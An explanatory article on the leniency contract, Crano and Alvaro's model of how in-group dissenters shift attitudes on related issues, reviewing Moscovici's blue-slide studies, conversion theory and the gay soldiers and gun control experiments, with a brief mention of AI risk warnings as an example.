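# The leniency contract: how dissent from inside a group changes related attitudes, and whether this applies to AI risk warnings

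## What puzzle was the leniency contract meant to solve?

The leniency contract is a social psychology model of what happens when a group member argues for something that most of the group rejects. The psychologists William Crano and Eusebio Alvaro developed it in the 1990s. They proposed that the majority listens politely to a dissenter from its own group, raises few objections, and keeps its opinion, but shifts toward the dissenter's side on a related issue that the dissenter never mentioned. The "contract" is a metaphor for an unspoken bargain in which the dissenter gets a civil hearing and in return accepts that the group will not change its mind. If Crano and Alvaro are right, a machine learning engineer who warns colleagues that AI could end in catastrophe might convince few of them and still change their views on regulating the field.

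The leniency contract is a model of minority influence, the process by which people with a less common opinion change the views of a majority. Social psychologists came to this subject late. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch ran experiments in which one participant sat among confederates (people secretly working for the experimenter) who all gave the same wrong answer, and he recorded how often the participant went along. *Minority Influence* (Prislin, 2022) describes decades of similar research, in which psychologists treated influence as flowing only from majorities to minorities.

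Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist in Paris, thought that numbers and authority could not fully explain influence. Galileo and the suffragettes had neither, yet they prevailed. Moscovici argued that they did so through tenacity, because a few people who keep giving the same answer and refuse every compromise create a conflict that everyone else has to deal with.

### The blue slides

In 1969 Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux tested this by reversing Asch's set-up. Groups of six looked at blue slides that differed only in brightness and named the colour of each one in front of the group. Everyone had first passed a colour vision test, so nobody could blame an odd answer on bad eyesight. Two of the six were confederates who called every slide green.

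The four real participants in each group then answered "green" 8.42 percent of the time, according to Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016) in *Minority Influence*. In a control group with no confederates, the figure was 0.25 percent. When the confederates were inconsistent, saying green on two thirds of the trials and blue on the rest, it was 1.25 percent, which did not differ reliably from the control group. So consistency mattered, though the effect was small.

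The more surprising result came afterwards, when each participant, alone, named the colours of blue-green disks in what looked like an unrelated experiment. Those who had sat with the consistent minority called some disks green that people usually see as closer to blue. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) recall in *Studies in Social Influence* that this shift was more common among participants who had never given way in the group than among those who had.

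In 1976 Moscovici and Lage compared minorities with majorities directly. In some groups two confederates faced four participants, and in others four confederates faced two. Butera and colleagues give these results:

| Who said "green" | "Green" answers from participants | Shift on the later colour test? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent majority | 40.16% | No |
| Inconsistent majority | 12.07% | No |
| Consistent minority | 10.07% | Yes |
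| Inconsistent minority | 0.75% | No |
| Nobody (control group) | 1.22% | (baseline) |

The majority got four times as much open agreement as the minority, and none of it lasted into the private test.

The participants' eyesight may not have changed. Moscovici and Personnaz conceded that people who had repeatedly heard the word "green" might simply have been readier to use it. To check, they asked about the afterimage people see when a coloured slide disappears. Even at the time, they called the phenomenon suggestive but not firmly established, and later researchers could not get the afterimage measure to work as they had claimed. But the idea that a minority might affect something other than people's open answers outlasted the slide experiments.

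### Conversion theory

Moscovici generalized the pattern in 1980 as conversion theory, which holds that people comply openly with majorities but change their views privately in response to minorities.

The reasoning is that when most of the people in a room disagree with you, you assume they are probably right, or at least entitled to their view, and you focus on why you don't see what they see. You can end the disagreement by saying what they say, which hardly requires looking at the slide again, and once you are alone you see what you saw before.

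Now suppose that only two people disagree with you. At first you think they are wrong, but they persist, they seem sure of themselves, and you can't blame poor eyesight or bad faith. You begin to wonder whether they might be right, so you look harder at the slide and try to see it their way. Moscovici called this checking of the object "validation", and contrasted it with the "comparison" that a majority prompts, in which you compare your answer with other people's. You still do not say "green", because that would make you a deviant too. But looking harder may have changed your judgement, perhaps without your noticing, and the change shows up later, in private. The name "conversion" is borrowed from religion, where it means a fundamental change in a person's outlook.

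Prislin reports that later researchers have doubted that minorities influence people through a distinct process. But a different gap in the theory mattered more for the leniency contract. Moscovici's experiments defined a minority by its number of members, which leaves open whether the dissenters belong to the same group as their audience.

### Few in opinion, or from another group

"Minority" has at least two easily confused meanings. It can mean a small number of people with an unusual opinion, or a social group set apart from the wider society, such as an ethnic or religious minority. Seyranian, Atuel and Crano (2008), in *Dimensions of Majority and Minority Groups*, asked 77 students in Southern California to finish sentences beginning "A minority is" and "A majority is". The students mostly wrote about social categories like ethnicity, gender and class, and many wrote about power. Unusual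 opinions came up so rarely that the researchers dropped opinion from their list of categories. Laboratory studies, following Asch and Moscovici, had mostly defined minorities by size alone. But size is a poor measure of the other things people mean by the word, such as lack of power. The British held power in nineteenth-century India despite being few, while Black South Africans were oppressed under apartheid even though they outnumbered white South Africans.

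The important distinction for persuasion is whether the dissenter belongs to the audience's own group. A surgeon who tells other surgeons that a common operation does no good is an in-group minority, meaning someone with an uncommon opinion who belongs to the same group as the audience. A campaigner from a patients' association who tells them the same thing is an out-group minority, because the campaigner doesn't belong to their group. Even if both make the same claim with the same evidence, the surgeons are unlikely to respond to them in the same way.

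Much of the early research could not separate these cases. Alvaro and Crano (2017), in *Reflections on Gabriel Mugny's Contributions to Attitude-Centric Theory and Research*, point out that it used "minority" and "out-group" as synonyms. So if a minority speaker failed to persuade, the researcher could not tell whether the audience objected to the opinion or to the person.

Anne Maass and Russell Clark began working on the problem in the early 1980s by studying what they called double minorities, people who differ from the majority both in opinion and in some social characteristic. In one of their studies, described in Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*, a gay minority arguing for gay rights had less influence on a straight majority than a straight minority did. That fits the idea that people are less receptive to outsiders, but a gay speaker also has an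 obvious stake in the question, and that alone might lead an audience to discount the argument. Juan Antonio Pérez and Gabriel Mugny then deliberately varied the speaker's group membership in a 1987 study of attitudes to abortion.

How researchers define a minority affects what they find. Butera and colleagues report that when Wood and colleagues pooled the available studies in 1994, the conversion pattern was stronger where the minority was a social group, typically one that society regards as deviant, than where it was just a small number of people. So outsiders, or at least people of low standing, sometimes have influence, and a theory of minority influence needs to account for both how many people are in the minority and which group they belong to.

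In their model, Crano and Alvaro always define the majority as the in-group. A minority can be inside or outside that group, but by definition there can be no out-group majority.

### Where the change shows up

The model's other distinctions concern the audience. In the surgeon example, the message is that the hospital should stop performing a certain operation. The colleagues' view of that operation is the focal attitude, which means their attitude on the issue the message addresses. If they become more favorable to the proposal right away, that is immediate focal change, which is what most people mean by persuasion.

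Suppose instead that they keep defending the operation but become more willing to let patients seek a second opinion, which the surgeon never mentioned. This is indirect change, a shift on a related issue that the message did not address. If they dismiss the proposal in March but support it by autumn, that is delayed focal change, a shift on the issue the message did address, which appears only some time later.

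Whether an answer is public or private is separate from whether it concerns the focal issue or a related one. For example, a confidential questionnaire can ask about the focal issue, and a group can vote on a related issue by a show of hands. Moscovici's followers looked for hidden influence in private answers, late answers and answers about related issues, and it is easy to mistake a finding about one of these for a finding about the others.

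The word "indirect" also caused confusion because researchers used it for different effects. Moscovici and Personnaz used it for changes in the afterimages people reported. The American psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who studied creativity, used it to mean that people who had met a dissenting minority came up with solutions nobody had proposed. Mugny and Pérez narrowed it to attitudes on issues the minority had not explicitly addressed, and Crano and Alvaro use it in roughly that sense. Evidence that people name a colour differently or solve a puzzle more inventively is therefore weak evidence that they will change an opinion nobody has challenged.

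One of the first studies to leave perception behind was about pop music. Aebischer, Hewstone and Henderson (1984), in *Minority influence and musical preference*, gave 168 French fifteen-year-olds the results of an opinion poll of pupils from two types of secondary school. The poll pressed them away from hard rock and towards new wave. For some of the teenagers it represented the taste of a social majority, for others that of a social minority. The researchers then measured a preference that the poll had not pressed, between hard rock and "contemporary" music. The teenagers moved further towards contemporary music when the source was the minority, a difference that chance alone would produce less than two times in a hundred. The movement was especially large among those already open to influence, and when the pressure on them was weak. (In their retrospective, Alvaro and Crano describe the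 minority as one that preferred hard rock, but Aebischer and colleagues have the influence running away from hard rock.)

This is a modest indirect change. New wave and contemporary music are fairly similar, and because hard rock was one side of both comparisons, a teenager who had only come to like hard rock less would count as having changed on the second. The study did extend Moscovici's idea from laboratory judgements of colour to matters of taste, using a minority defined by social category and not just by number.

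### Crano and Alvaro's question

Crano and Alvaro took up minority influence when research on it was at its height. Prislin counts 238 empirical studies from 1960 to the end of 2011, with a peak in the 1990s, and only 33 more by the end of 2020. Their first joint paper on the subject, published in 1996, was about what people think as they take in a message from a minority or a majority. The central experiments followed in 1997. Three papers came out in 1998. One placed the leniency contract inside a wider scheme, the context/comparison model, which also covers majorities. Another revisited the contract itself, and the third, by Crano and Xin Chen, examined whether the effects last. Crano restated the model in book chapters in 2001 and 2010, in a 2009 journal article with Viviane Seyranian, and in a chapter with Alvaro dated both 2013 and 2014. In their 2017 retrospective, written at Claremont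 Graduate University in California, Crano and Alvaro look back on where the idea came from.

By the mid-1990s, researchers studying minority influence had two puzzling findings. Minorities often had no effect on the issue they argued about until some time had passed. Sometimes they immediately changed attitudes on a related issue but not on the one they argued about. Neither result appeared in every study. It was also unclear whether the second was specific to minorities, because researchers who studied persuasion by majorities had usually measured one attitude at a time and would have missed it.

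The second finding is puzzling because the related opinion changes even though the focal attitude does not. On the usual account of persuasion, a listener accepts the conclusion someone argues for, which may then lead them to revise other opinions that depend on it. The focal attitude therefore has to change first.

Conversion theory only partly solves the puzzle. Fear of looking deviant explains why people won't side with a minority in front of others. It explains less well why they would still resist the minority's position on a confidential questionnaire, unless they also dislike admitting to themselves that they agree with the minority. And if they had considered the minority's case carefully and found some merit in it, one would expect their views on that issue to change first.

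The clearest example comes from Alvaro and Crano (1997), *Indirect Minority Influence*. Students read an argument for banning homosexual soldiers, which the experimenters attributed to a minority of their fellow students. Their opinion of the ban did not change, but they became less favourable to gun control. The argument had not mentioned guns, and preliminary research indicated that students did not see the two issues as connected, so they can hardly have reasoned from one to the other. The puzzle is why an argument would change people's views on an issue it never mentioned but not on the issue it addressed.

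## How is the leniency contract supposed to work, step by step?

Crano and Alvaro propose that people can reject a conclusion without rejecting the arguments for it. A student who reads a fellow student's case against gay soldiers may decide early to keep her own view. She then has little reason to pick the case apart, so its points stay in her mind unanswered and can affect her views on other things. If an outsider had made the same case, she would have picked it apart or ignored it.

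### How the audience treats the dissenter

The process starts when the audience recognizes the speaker as a member of its own group. If a patients' campaigner criticizes a common operation, surgeons can attribute the disagreement to her being a campaigner. Alvaro and Crano argue that people expect to differ from outsiders on matters of opinion, and may even want to, so the surgeons have nothing to resolve. If another surgeon makes the same criticism, the others want a way to keep their view of the operation while holding the group together, and leniency provides one.

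Who counts as one of the group can depend on the setting. In a 1999 study that Butera and colleagues describe, David and Turner gave feminists a message from an extreme minority of feminists. They drew some participants' attention to differences among feminists, so that the extremists would look like outsiders. They drew other participants' attention to the difference between feminists and everyone else, so that the extremists would look like insiders. Participants later moved toward the extremists' view only when the extremists looked like insiders.

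It is less clear how readily people sort minorities into in-group and out-group without prompting. This distinction did not emerge as a theme in the descriptions that Seyranian and colleagues collected, but their students were describing minorities in general. Someone listening to a particular speaker may well notice whether the speaker is "one of us".

The audience must also feel that the message doesn't threaten the group. Alvaro and Crano mean a threat to the group's entitativity, which is how far it holds together as a single unit, or in the extreme case to its existence. A surgeon who questions one operation doesn't put surgery at risk, but one who argued that hospitals should close their surgical departments would, and could not count on a polite hearing. Other cases are harder to classify. Students may value their university as a home of progressive thought, and Alvaro and Crano had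 to assume that an argument against gay soldiers didn't threaten that identity. Unless researchers measure the threat before an experiment, they can explain away any failed prediction by saying that the message was too threatening.

If the speaker belongs to the group and the message seems safe, the audience listens. Alvaro and Crano attribute this to courtesy, curiosity and a wish for harmony. The audience does little counterarguing (thinking up objections while taking in a message) and refrains from derogation (judging the speaker harshly to dismiss the message). Both are ordinary defences against persuasion that people use freely against outsiders.

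Even so, the audience does not agree. Groups rarely give up an important position because one of their own members objects, and on Alvaro and Crano's account both sides understand this. Listening to the dissenter therefore poses little risk to the group's position. For example, a surgeon who is sure that the department will go on operating can listen to a colleague's evidence without getting defensive.

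It is unclear how literally to take the bargain. Alvaro and Crano call the audience's side of it unconscious, but they also say both parties recognize that the minority will not prevail. In an experiment like the one on gay soldiers, there is no actual dissenter to accept any terms, so the bargain is an interpretation of how the audience behaves. Researchers can measure that behavior by testing whether people raise fewer objections to an in-group dissenter, judge the dissenter more kindly, and shift on a related issue.

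A polite hearing is necessary for indirect change, but the dissenter also needs good arguments. In *A Recipe for Social Change*, Jung and Bramson (2016) summarize the theory as saying that the quality of the message is decisive once the audience has agreed to listen. They add that in Crano and Alvaro's experiments, an in-group minority had indirect influence when people saw its position as distinctive and its members stuck to it over time.

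### How the change reaches another issue

Crano and Alvaro use memory research to explain how the unanswered arguments can affect an issue that the speaker never mentioned. In an associative network, each idea is a node, and links of varying strength join it to other nodes. When something brings one idea to mind, some activation spreads along the links to its neighbours, which is why people who have just read "doctor" are quicker to recognize "nurse".

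Crano and Alvaro treat attitudes as nodes of this kind. A message about the operation activates a surgeon's attitude to the operation, which then activates the surgeon's attitude to second opinions. The surgeon does not control this and does not have to know that the two are linked. Both attitudes may depend on how far the surgeon thinks patients should defer to doctors, but the model does not require a shared principle that anyone could state.

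According to Alvaro and Crano, Mugny and Pérez instead held that a listener works out the general principle behind the minority's position and then applies it to other issues. This is easy to imagine in Mugny and Pérez's 1987 study, where the message was about abortion and the related issue was contraception, but much harder with gay soldiers and gun control, which students did not see as connected.

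But an attitude can be activated without changing. A student who supports both gay soldiers and gun control might think of gun control while reading about gay soldiers and still support it as much as before. For her attitude to gun control to change, the arguments she reads have to exert some pressure, and the two issues have to be linked so that a push towards the conservative side of one is also a push towards the conservative side of the other. A network of associations can explain which attitudes are likely to be affected, but the pressure has to come from something else.

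### Accepting first and rejecting later

Crano and Alvaro find it in a theory of belief that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert developed in the early 1990s by contrasting two philosophers. By Gilbert's account, Descartes held that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it, while Spinoza held that understanding a statement already involves accepting it as true, and that rejecting it is a separate, later act that takes effort.

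If the Spinozan view is right, people who are busy or distracted will believe too much, because they have already accepted a claim by the time distraction interferes with rejecting it. Crano and Alvaro add a social reason for not making the effort to reject it. Suppose the dissenting surgeon says that patients who had physiotherapy recovered as well as those who had the operation. A colleague accepts this for a moment. To reject it, he would have to remember studies that found otherwise, or ask whether the physiotherapy patients were less ill to begin with. He would make that effort if the campaigner had said it. But a fellow surgeon said it, and nothing is going to change anyway, so he doesn't bother and goes on half believing it.

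A Cartesian listener who didn't examine the claim would suspend judgement instead of accepting it, and it is hard to see how a claim he had not accepted could change any of his views. So leniency helps the dissenter only if people accept unexamined claims by default. Mugny, who thought that conflict rather than leniency drives minority influence, took the Cartesian side. Alvaro and Crano note that he cited the philosopher Émile-Auguste Chartier's remark "To think is to say no".

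Gilbert's theory is controversial. Many philosophers and psychologists still think people can consider a statement without believing it, an idea that goes back at least to the Stoics. But Crano and Alvaro could rely on a weaker claim, that what people hear from a trusted colleague and don't challenge tends to have a lasting effect on them. That would be enough to explain the surgeons example, and it doesn't require people to believe every sentence they understand.

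A more serious difficulty is that the account still doesn't explain why the colleague's view of the operation doesn't change first, if he has accepted the surgeon's points. Alvaro and Crano take resistance on that issue as given. One possible explanation is that he treats the arguments and the conclusion separately. He can reject "we should stop operating" in a moment, out of habit or loyalty, but refuting the evidence on physiotherapy and each of the other arguments would take much longer. He may therefore reject the conclusion and still accept the premises, which is inconsistent but not unusual.

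The need for good arguments raises another problem, because a listener who never questioned an argument would be moved as easily by bad ones as by good ones. Alvaro and Crano describe the audience as attending to the message but processing it uncritically, so their account seems to need a listener who notices that an argument is good but has no wish to attack it. Moscovici's listener studies the minority's case closely to see whether it has any merit. An experimenter could try to distinguish the two accounts by giving people weak arguments from an in-group minority. These arguments should have no influence if people study them closely, but at least some should have influence if people are lenient.

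### A worked example

The following arithmetic illustrates how the parts fit together. The formula and numbers are invented for this example and do not come from Crano and Alvaro.

*shift on the related issue = push of the message × share that survives counterarguing × strength of the link*

Suppose the argument against the operation would move an uncritical listener 2 points on an attitude scale. After listeners counterargue, 80 percent of that effect remains if a fellow surgeon made the argument, and 20 percent remains if the campaigner did. The link between attitudes to the operation and attitudes to second opinions has a strength of 0.4. The surgeon therefore moves colleagues' attitudes to second opinions by 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.64 points, and the campaigner moves them by 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 points.

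The surgeon's effect is four times as large, and all of the difference comes from counterarguing. But other changes would shrink the surgeon's effect just as much. If the link had a strength of only 0.1, the surgeon would move colleagues by 2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16 points, the same as the campaigner. With the original link but weak arguments that push by only half a point, the shift would again be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16 points. An experimenter who finds a small shift on the related issue therefore can't tell from that alone whether the audience was hostile, the issues were barely connected or the arguments were weak. To find out, the experimenter would have to measure people's objections and the link separately.

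The formula doesn't predict how views of the operation itself will change. In the surgeon's case, 1.6 points of pressure remain, which alone would move colleagues' views of the operation by about that much. But Crano and Alvaro predict that those views will hardly move. The refusal to agree must therefore cancel almost all of the pressure on the focal attitude while leaving the related attitude exposed to it. This is the model's most distinctive assumption, and it doesn't come from the network or Gilbert's theory.

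### Matters of taste and matters of fact

Alvaro and Crano expect the outsider's disadvantage described so far to apply to subjective issues, meaning matters of taste or opinion. On objective issues, which have a correct answer, they propose that the disadvantage may shrink and that outsiders may even be more persuasive than insiders.

Members of a group can all be wrong in the same way. Twenty surgeons who trained in the same hospital and read the same journals do not provide twenty independent checks on whether an operation works. Statisticians at a national health registry, working from their own records, are unlikely to have made the same mistakes, so surgeons who want the right answer have a reason to look at the figures. Butera and colleagues describe similar reasoning in research on consensus, where agreement makes a view seem more correct as long as the people who agree seem independent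 of one another. On a matter of taste, the surgeons don't need an independent check and can simply conclude that statisticians care about different things.

The advantage depends on the audience treating the question as factual. Whether patients can walk without pain a year after the operation is a factual question, but whether the relief is worth the risk depends partly on values. Surgeons who dislike the registry's figures can call the choice of treatment a matter of clinical judgement, and the usual bias against outsiders then returns. Alvaro and Crano therefore advise out-group minorities to stress that their case is factual and to guard against the majority redefining it as a matter of opinion.

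There is less evidence about factual questions, since most research on minorities and attitudes has dealt with opinions. An experiment that Mugny published in 1984 suggests that a factual question can also reduce a minority's influence. Using a task like Asch's, Mugny first found the familiar pattern, in which the majority had open influence and the minority had hidden influence. He then told other participants that the task involved optical illusions, and used a ruler to show them that lines which looked different were the same length. With these participants, only the majority had any influence, both open and hidden. Butera and colleagues conclude that when people think one side must be wrong, they assume it is the minority.

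Mugny compared a majority with a minority, not insiders with outsiders, so his result does not directly contradict Alvaro and Crano. But it suggests that a question being factual is not enough to help a dissenter. The audience also needs a reason to think the dissenter has noticed something the audience missed, and the dissenter being an outsider is only one such reason.

### What the wider model predicts

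The leniency contract is part of Crano's broader context/comparison model. He presents the model in a chapter of the book *Majority and Minority Influence*, where he combines classic persuasion theory with research on social categories and relations between groups.

Jung and Bramson turned the difference between majority and minority influence into a few rules for a computer simulation. Each simulated person holds two yes-or-no attitudes and has eight neighbours, who count as the in-group. The person meets one neighbour at random and compares views on one issue. If they disagree and most of the neighbours share that neighbour's view, the person adopts it. If only a minority share it, the person keeps their view on that issue and changes the *other* attitude to match, provided that the dissenter's two attitudes are consistent with each other.

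Those rules don't cover outsiders, the kind of question or how much people care about the answer. How much they care matters because a vested interest, meaning a personal stake in the outcome, makes an attitude harder to change. For example, a surgeon whose income depends on an operation has a vested attitude to it, while one who has never performed it probably has a weak attitude.

The table below shows what to expect from each kind of speaker. Predictions in plain type are Alvaro and Crano's, and apply to established attitudes. Those in italics are less certain inferences from the model and related research.

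| Audience's attitude | Kind of question | Majority | In-group minority | Out-group minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vested or firmly held | Taste | *Open agreement, with private change if the arguments are strong* | No change on the focal issue, but change on a related one | Dismissal and little or no change |
| Vested or firmly held | Fact | *The same, with wide agreement also counting as evidence* | *A polite hearing and indirect change, but little value as an independent check* | A better hearing than on matters of taste, and possibly more influence than an in-group minority |
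| Weak | Taste | *Ready agreement on the focal issue* | *Some change on the focal issue, because people have less to defend* | *Little change* |
| Weak | Fact | *Ready agreement, because people take consensus as a sign of truth* | *Some change on the focal issue* | *Some change on the focal issue, if the outsider seems independent and well informed* |

The rows for weak attitudes are the least secure. Alvaro and Crano limit their account to people who already hold a view that the message contradicts. They say the standard rules do not apply when people are forming an attitude for the first time. A weak attitude lies between an established view and no view, so it is hard to say how weak an attitude must be before there is nothing to defend and leniency stops mattering.

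Research on how carefully people read messages also complicates the table. Butera and colleagues describe experiments in which Erb and others compared people who already opposed a message with people whose views were moderate. Opponents thought harder about the message when it came from a minority, as Moscovici would expect, but people with moderate views thought harder when it came from a majority. So people with weak attitudes may agree readily with a majority, but not necessarily without thinking.

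Personal stakes also affect how much thought people give to a majority or minority message. In a 2003 study, Martin and Hewstone gave people one of two messages and attributed it to either a majority or a minority. One argued for a single European currency, which participants expected to leave them worse off. The other argued for legalizing voluntary euthanasia, which threatened no such loss. People thought more about the currency message when a majority backed it, and more about the euthanasia message when a minority did.

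This is awkward for the leniency contract, which requires the audience to keep its position but still take in what the dissenter says. A vested interest makes people more likely to keep their position, but it may also make them stop listening if the dissenter asks them to accept a personal loss. Martin and Hewstone compared majorities with minorities, so they did not test whether an in-group dissenter could keep such people listening. Still, their results suggest that the leniency contract should work best on issues where people have a settled view but little to lose personally. For example, a surgeon who believes in an operation but rarely performs it would be a better listener than one who earns a living from it.

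## What did the founding experiments find?

Between 1996 and 1998, Crano and Alvaro tested the model by giving students a message and varying who had supposedly written it. In the basic design, the source was a majority of the students' own group, a minority of that group, or a minority of another group. Comparing the in-group minority with the out-group minority shows the effect of belonging to the audience's group, and comparing it with the majority shows the effect of being in the minority.

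*Attitude change* (Wood, 2000), a review of persuasion research, describes two obstacles that minorities usually face. Most people do not look to a minority for guidance, so they have little reason to listen to its arguments. When they do listen, they tend to find fault because the minority's position is unpopular. Wood concludes that in-group minorities overcame both obstacles in Crano's experiments.

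### What people remembered

The 1996 paper is about how people think about a message, and its results mostly concern attention. In Jung and Bramson's summary, people who received a message from an in-group minority elaborated on it more and recalled its contents better than people who received one from a majority or an out-group minority. Elaborating means connecting a message's points with what you already know, as when a claim about physiotherapy reminds a surgeon of a former patient.

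Good recall is evidence of attention, but not of leniency, because hostile readers can learn a message well in order to attack it. Researchers therefore also need to know how many objections people raised. People who remember a message well and raise few objections have probably given it a lenient hearing, while those who raise few objections but remember little may just have ignored it.

The recall result seems to fit Wood's account of the listener better than the Spinozan one. In the Spinozan account, listeners half believe a claim because rejecting it takes too much effort. In Wood's, they process the message carefully because the position is distinctive, but with an open mind because the speaker is one of the group. Careful processing would explain why people elaborate on the message and remember it, and also why the quality of the arguments matters.

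In their retrospective, Alvaro and Crano list the 1996 paper among the studies in which a related attitude changed but the focal attitude did not, so this pattern appeared before their better-known experiments on gay soldiers and gun control.

### Issues that students did not connect

Those experiments improved on Pérez and Mugny's 1987 study of abortion, which Alvaro and Crano describe. Its participants were 165 Spanish schoolgirls aged 15 to 18, most of whom opposed abortion. They read a strong message in favour of voluntary abortion, supposedly from a minority of either women or men. They then learned that either women or men opposed five of its claims. The female minority had no clear effect on the girls' attitudes to abortion, but made their attitudes to contraception more liberal.

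This is indirect change, but the girls could have reasoned from one issue to the other. The study also included no message from a majority, so it could not show whether only minorities produce indirect change. Some girls may also have discounted the out-group's message because it came from men, who do not get pregnant.

In a preliminary study with 408 participants, Alvaro and Crano therefore looked for, and found, pairs of attitudes that were related without the students realizing it. The two attitudes in each pair correlated significantly and lay close together on a map that the researchers made by multidimensional scaling.

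Multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances into a map. Given only the distances between ten towns, it can show roughly where the towns lie relative to one another. Researchers can map political issues the same way if they first measure how differently people respond to each.

In an example with invented numbers, students rate three proposals from 1 to 7 on two scales, harmful to beneficial and unfair to fair. Gun control gets average ratings of 5 and 6, admitting gay soldiers gets 6 and 5, and raising bus fares gets 2 and 2. The distance from gun control to admitting gay soldiers is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, and the distance from gun control to raising bus fares is √(3² + 4²), or 5. You could plot these proposals on graph paper because there are only two scales. When there are more, the method produces a simpler map that distorts the distances as little as possible.

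Bohner, Linne and colleagues (2020), in *Lateral Attitude Change*, followed this approach with German students, using four rating scales. They also explain that Alvaro and Crano checked awareness by asking their own students whether they would change their attitude to one issue if they had changed their attitude to the other. Alvaro and Crano took students who said no to be unaware of a link.

Answers to this question may understate what people know. A student who likes to think she judges every issue on its merits might say no even if she has noticed that her views are linked. Bohner and colleagues worried that people would try to present themselves in a good light, so they instead asked how likely *someone* who changed one attitude would be to change the other.

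With that wording, they could not find the kind of pair they wanted. Their focal issue was an unconditional basic income, and none of their candidate topics was close to it on the map but clearly separate from it in students' judgement. Quotas for women in senior management were close on both measures. Inclusive schooling, in which children with mental disabilities attend ordinary schools, came nearest to a hidden link. It was close to basic income on the map, but students thought it moderately likely that a change on one would go with a change on the other. So either the original question made links look more hidden than they were, or pairs like gay soldiers and gun control are hard to find.

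The preliminary study also has a limit, because its correlations compare different students. Students who support gun control may also tend to support gay soldiers because both positions are common in the same political party. That doesn't mean that changing one student's attitude on the first issue will change their attitude on the second. The preliminary study could identify good candidates for indirect change, but an experiment was needed to test whether the change happened.

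### The soldiers and the guns

The first experiment used a message about gay soldiers and had 222 participants. The researchers attributed the message to a majority, an in-group minority or an out-group minority. If equal numbers read each version, each had about 74 readers.

Alvaro and Crano found no direct influence from any source, including the majority. The shift against gun control appeared when the message came from the in-group minority. Participants also judged that minority more favourably than the other sources and argued against its message less strongly. Both differences were significant at the 5 percent level, meaning differences this large would occur less than one time in twenty if the source had no effect.

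The in-group minority did better than the out-group minority, as the model predicts. More surprisingly, it also did better than the majority. In the model, the majority is always the in-group, so belonging to the audience's group cannot be the whole reason for leniency.

One explanation, based on the idea of a bargain, is that students can be generous to a few dissenters because those dissenters are not going to prevail. If most of their fellow students disagree with them, they are under real pressure to change and have more reason to argue back. A simpler possibility is that students on a progressive campus may have doubted that most of their peers wanted to ban gay soldiers, and may have been irritated by an implausible source.

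The size of the effect on gun control is hard to judge because the paper's abstract gives sample sizes and significance levels but no means, cell sizes or effect sizes. With 74 people in each of two groups, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation would be enough for statistical significance.

The experiment found no change in views of the ban, but the message might have moved them slightly, by too little to detect. The model requires the related attitude to move more than the focal one. Showing this requires a direct comparison of the two shifts, which the abstract does not report. It isn't enough that one shift is significant and the other is not, because the two results could fall just on either side of the significance threshold.

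The second experiment, with 78 participants, swapped the two issues. The message was about gun control, and the related attitude was about gay soldiers. Alvaro and Crano report that the results were the same as in the first experiment.

In the second experiment, the message addressed guns instead of gay soldiers, and students' attitudes to gay soldiers changed while their attitudes to guns did not. In both experiments, then, students changed their attitude to the issue the message didn't address. If they had simply held firmer views about gay soldiers than about guns, their attitudes to guns would have changed both times.

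According to Bohner and colleagues, the second message argued for stricter gun control. If a minority held that view, most students must have been against stricter control, which is odd on a campus that Alvaro and Crano describe as a home of progressive thought. But students could on average be liberal about soldiers and conservative about guns, even if the most liberal students on one issue tended to be the most liberal on the other. If Bohner and colleagues are right about the message, the two experiments pushed students in opposite political directions, so a general drift to the right among the participants could not explain both results.

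The 1997 paper, as Bohner and colleagues quote it, proposes that people "resist so as to avoid identification with the minority position", which would explain why they resist only on the issue the message addresses. A student who changes her answer about gay soldiers has knowingly sided with the dissenters. If she doesn't realize that the issue of guns is related, she has no reason to guard her answer about it. This fits Wood's observation that minorities have most influence on measures where people are relatively unaware that their answers could align them with the minority.

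On this reading, the hidden link both rules out conscious reasoning and removes the motive to resist. But hiding the link can't be essential. The Spanish schoolgirls could surely see that contraception was related to abortion, and an in-group minority still changed their attitudes to contraception.

The second experiment was small. If it used the same three sources in equal numbers, each source had about 26 people. Later researchers have not always found the effect. Wood notes that minorities often have no impact even on indirect measures, and Bohner and colleagues found no indirect change in their version of the experiment, which had 180 students.

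### When the group is under threat

The third experiment, with 66 participants, tested only majorities. Alvaro and Crano found that when the participants' own group was under threat, a majority changed participants' attitudes on the issue it addressed but not on a related one. This was the reverse of the in-group minority's effect.

The in-group majority had no direct influence in the first experiment, so the threat may have been necessary for its arguments to change the focal attitude. Bohner and colleagues don't mention a threat when they write that the majority's arguments had this effect in Alvaro and Crano's research. People who feel that their group is in danger have a reason to unite, and the easiest way to do that is to agree with most of its members. A threat should reduce a dissenter's influence, because in the model leniency depends on the group feeling safe.

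The result poses a problem for the idea of linked attitudes. If pressure on one attitude can change another linked to it, this should presumably work in both directions, but here the focal attitude changed and the related one did not. Alvaro and Crano could answer that people who agree with a majority for the sake of the group do not think much about its arguments, so their agreement has little effect on related attitudes.

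*Indirect Attitude Change* (2025) gives this answer some support. It found that attitudes on the issue a message addressed (the focal attitudes) were generally associated with attitudes on more distant issues, and that change carried over more strongly when people thought more about the message. But this change starts with the focal attitude and spreads to related ones. It leaves open whether a related attitude can change while the focal attitude stays the same, as the leniency contract requires.

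### Standing out and persisting

The finding that persistence helps an in-group minority comes from Crano and Alvaro's 1998 paper revisiting the leniency contract, according to Jung and Bramson.

It is less clear which paper established that the position should also be distinctive, meaning it stands out from what others in the group think. Jung and Bramson date this finding to 1998, but they also date the first experiment on gay soldiers to 1998, when it actually appeared in 1997. The abstract of the 1997 paper already lists distinctiveness as one reason for an in-group minority's influence, along with the unexpectedness of its position and the identity it shares with the audience.

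Researchers have considered consistency important to minority influence since Moscovici's blue-slide experiments, but they disagree about why it matters. Sigall (2006) describes two explanations. The older one is that a consistent minority seems courageous and committed, so people think more carefully about what it says. The newer one, which Sigall traces partly to Crano and Alvaro (1998), is that people usually overlook minorities, and persistence gets minorities noticed.

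Suppose a surgeon criticizes the same operation at every monthly meeting, and the others start to take the criticism seriously. The older explanation is that they are responding to the surgeon's evident willingness to be unpopular. The newer one is that they barely noticed the criticism the first time, and repetition drew their attention to it. An experimenter could test these explanations by drawing attention to a minority's message without any show of commitment, such as by printing it on the front page of a newsletter. If the newer explanation is right, this should work as well as persistence.

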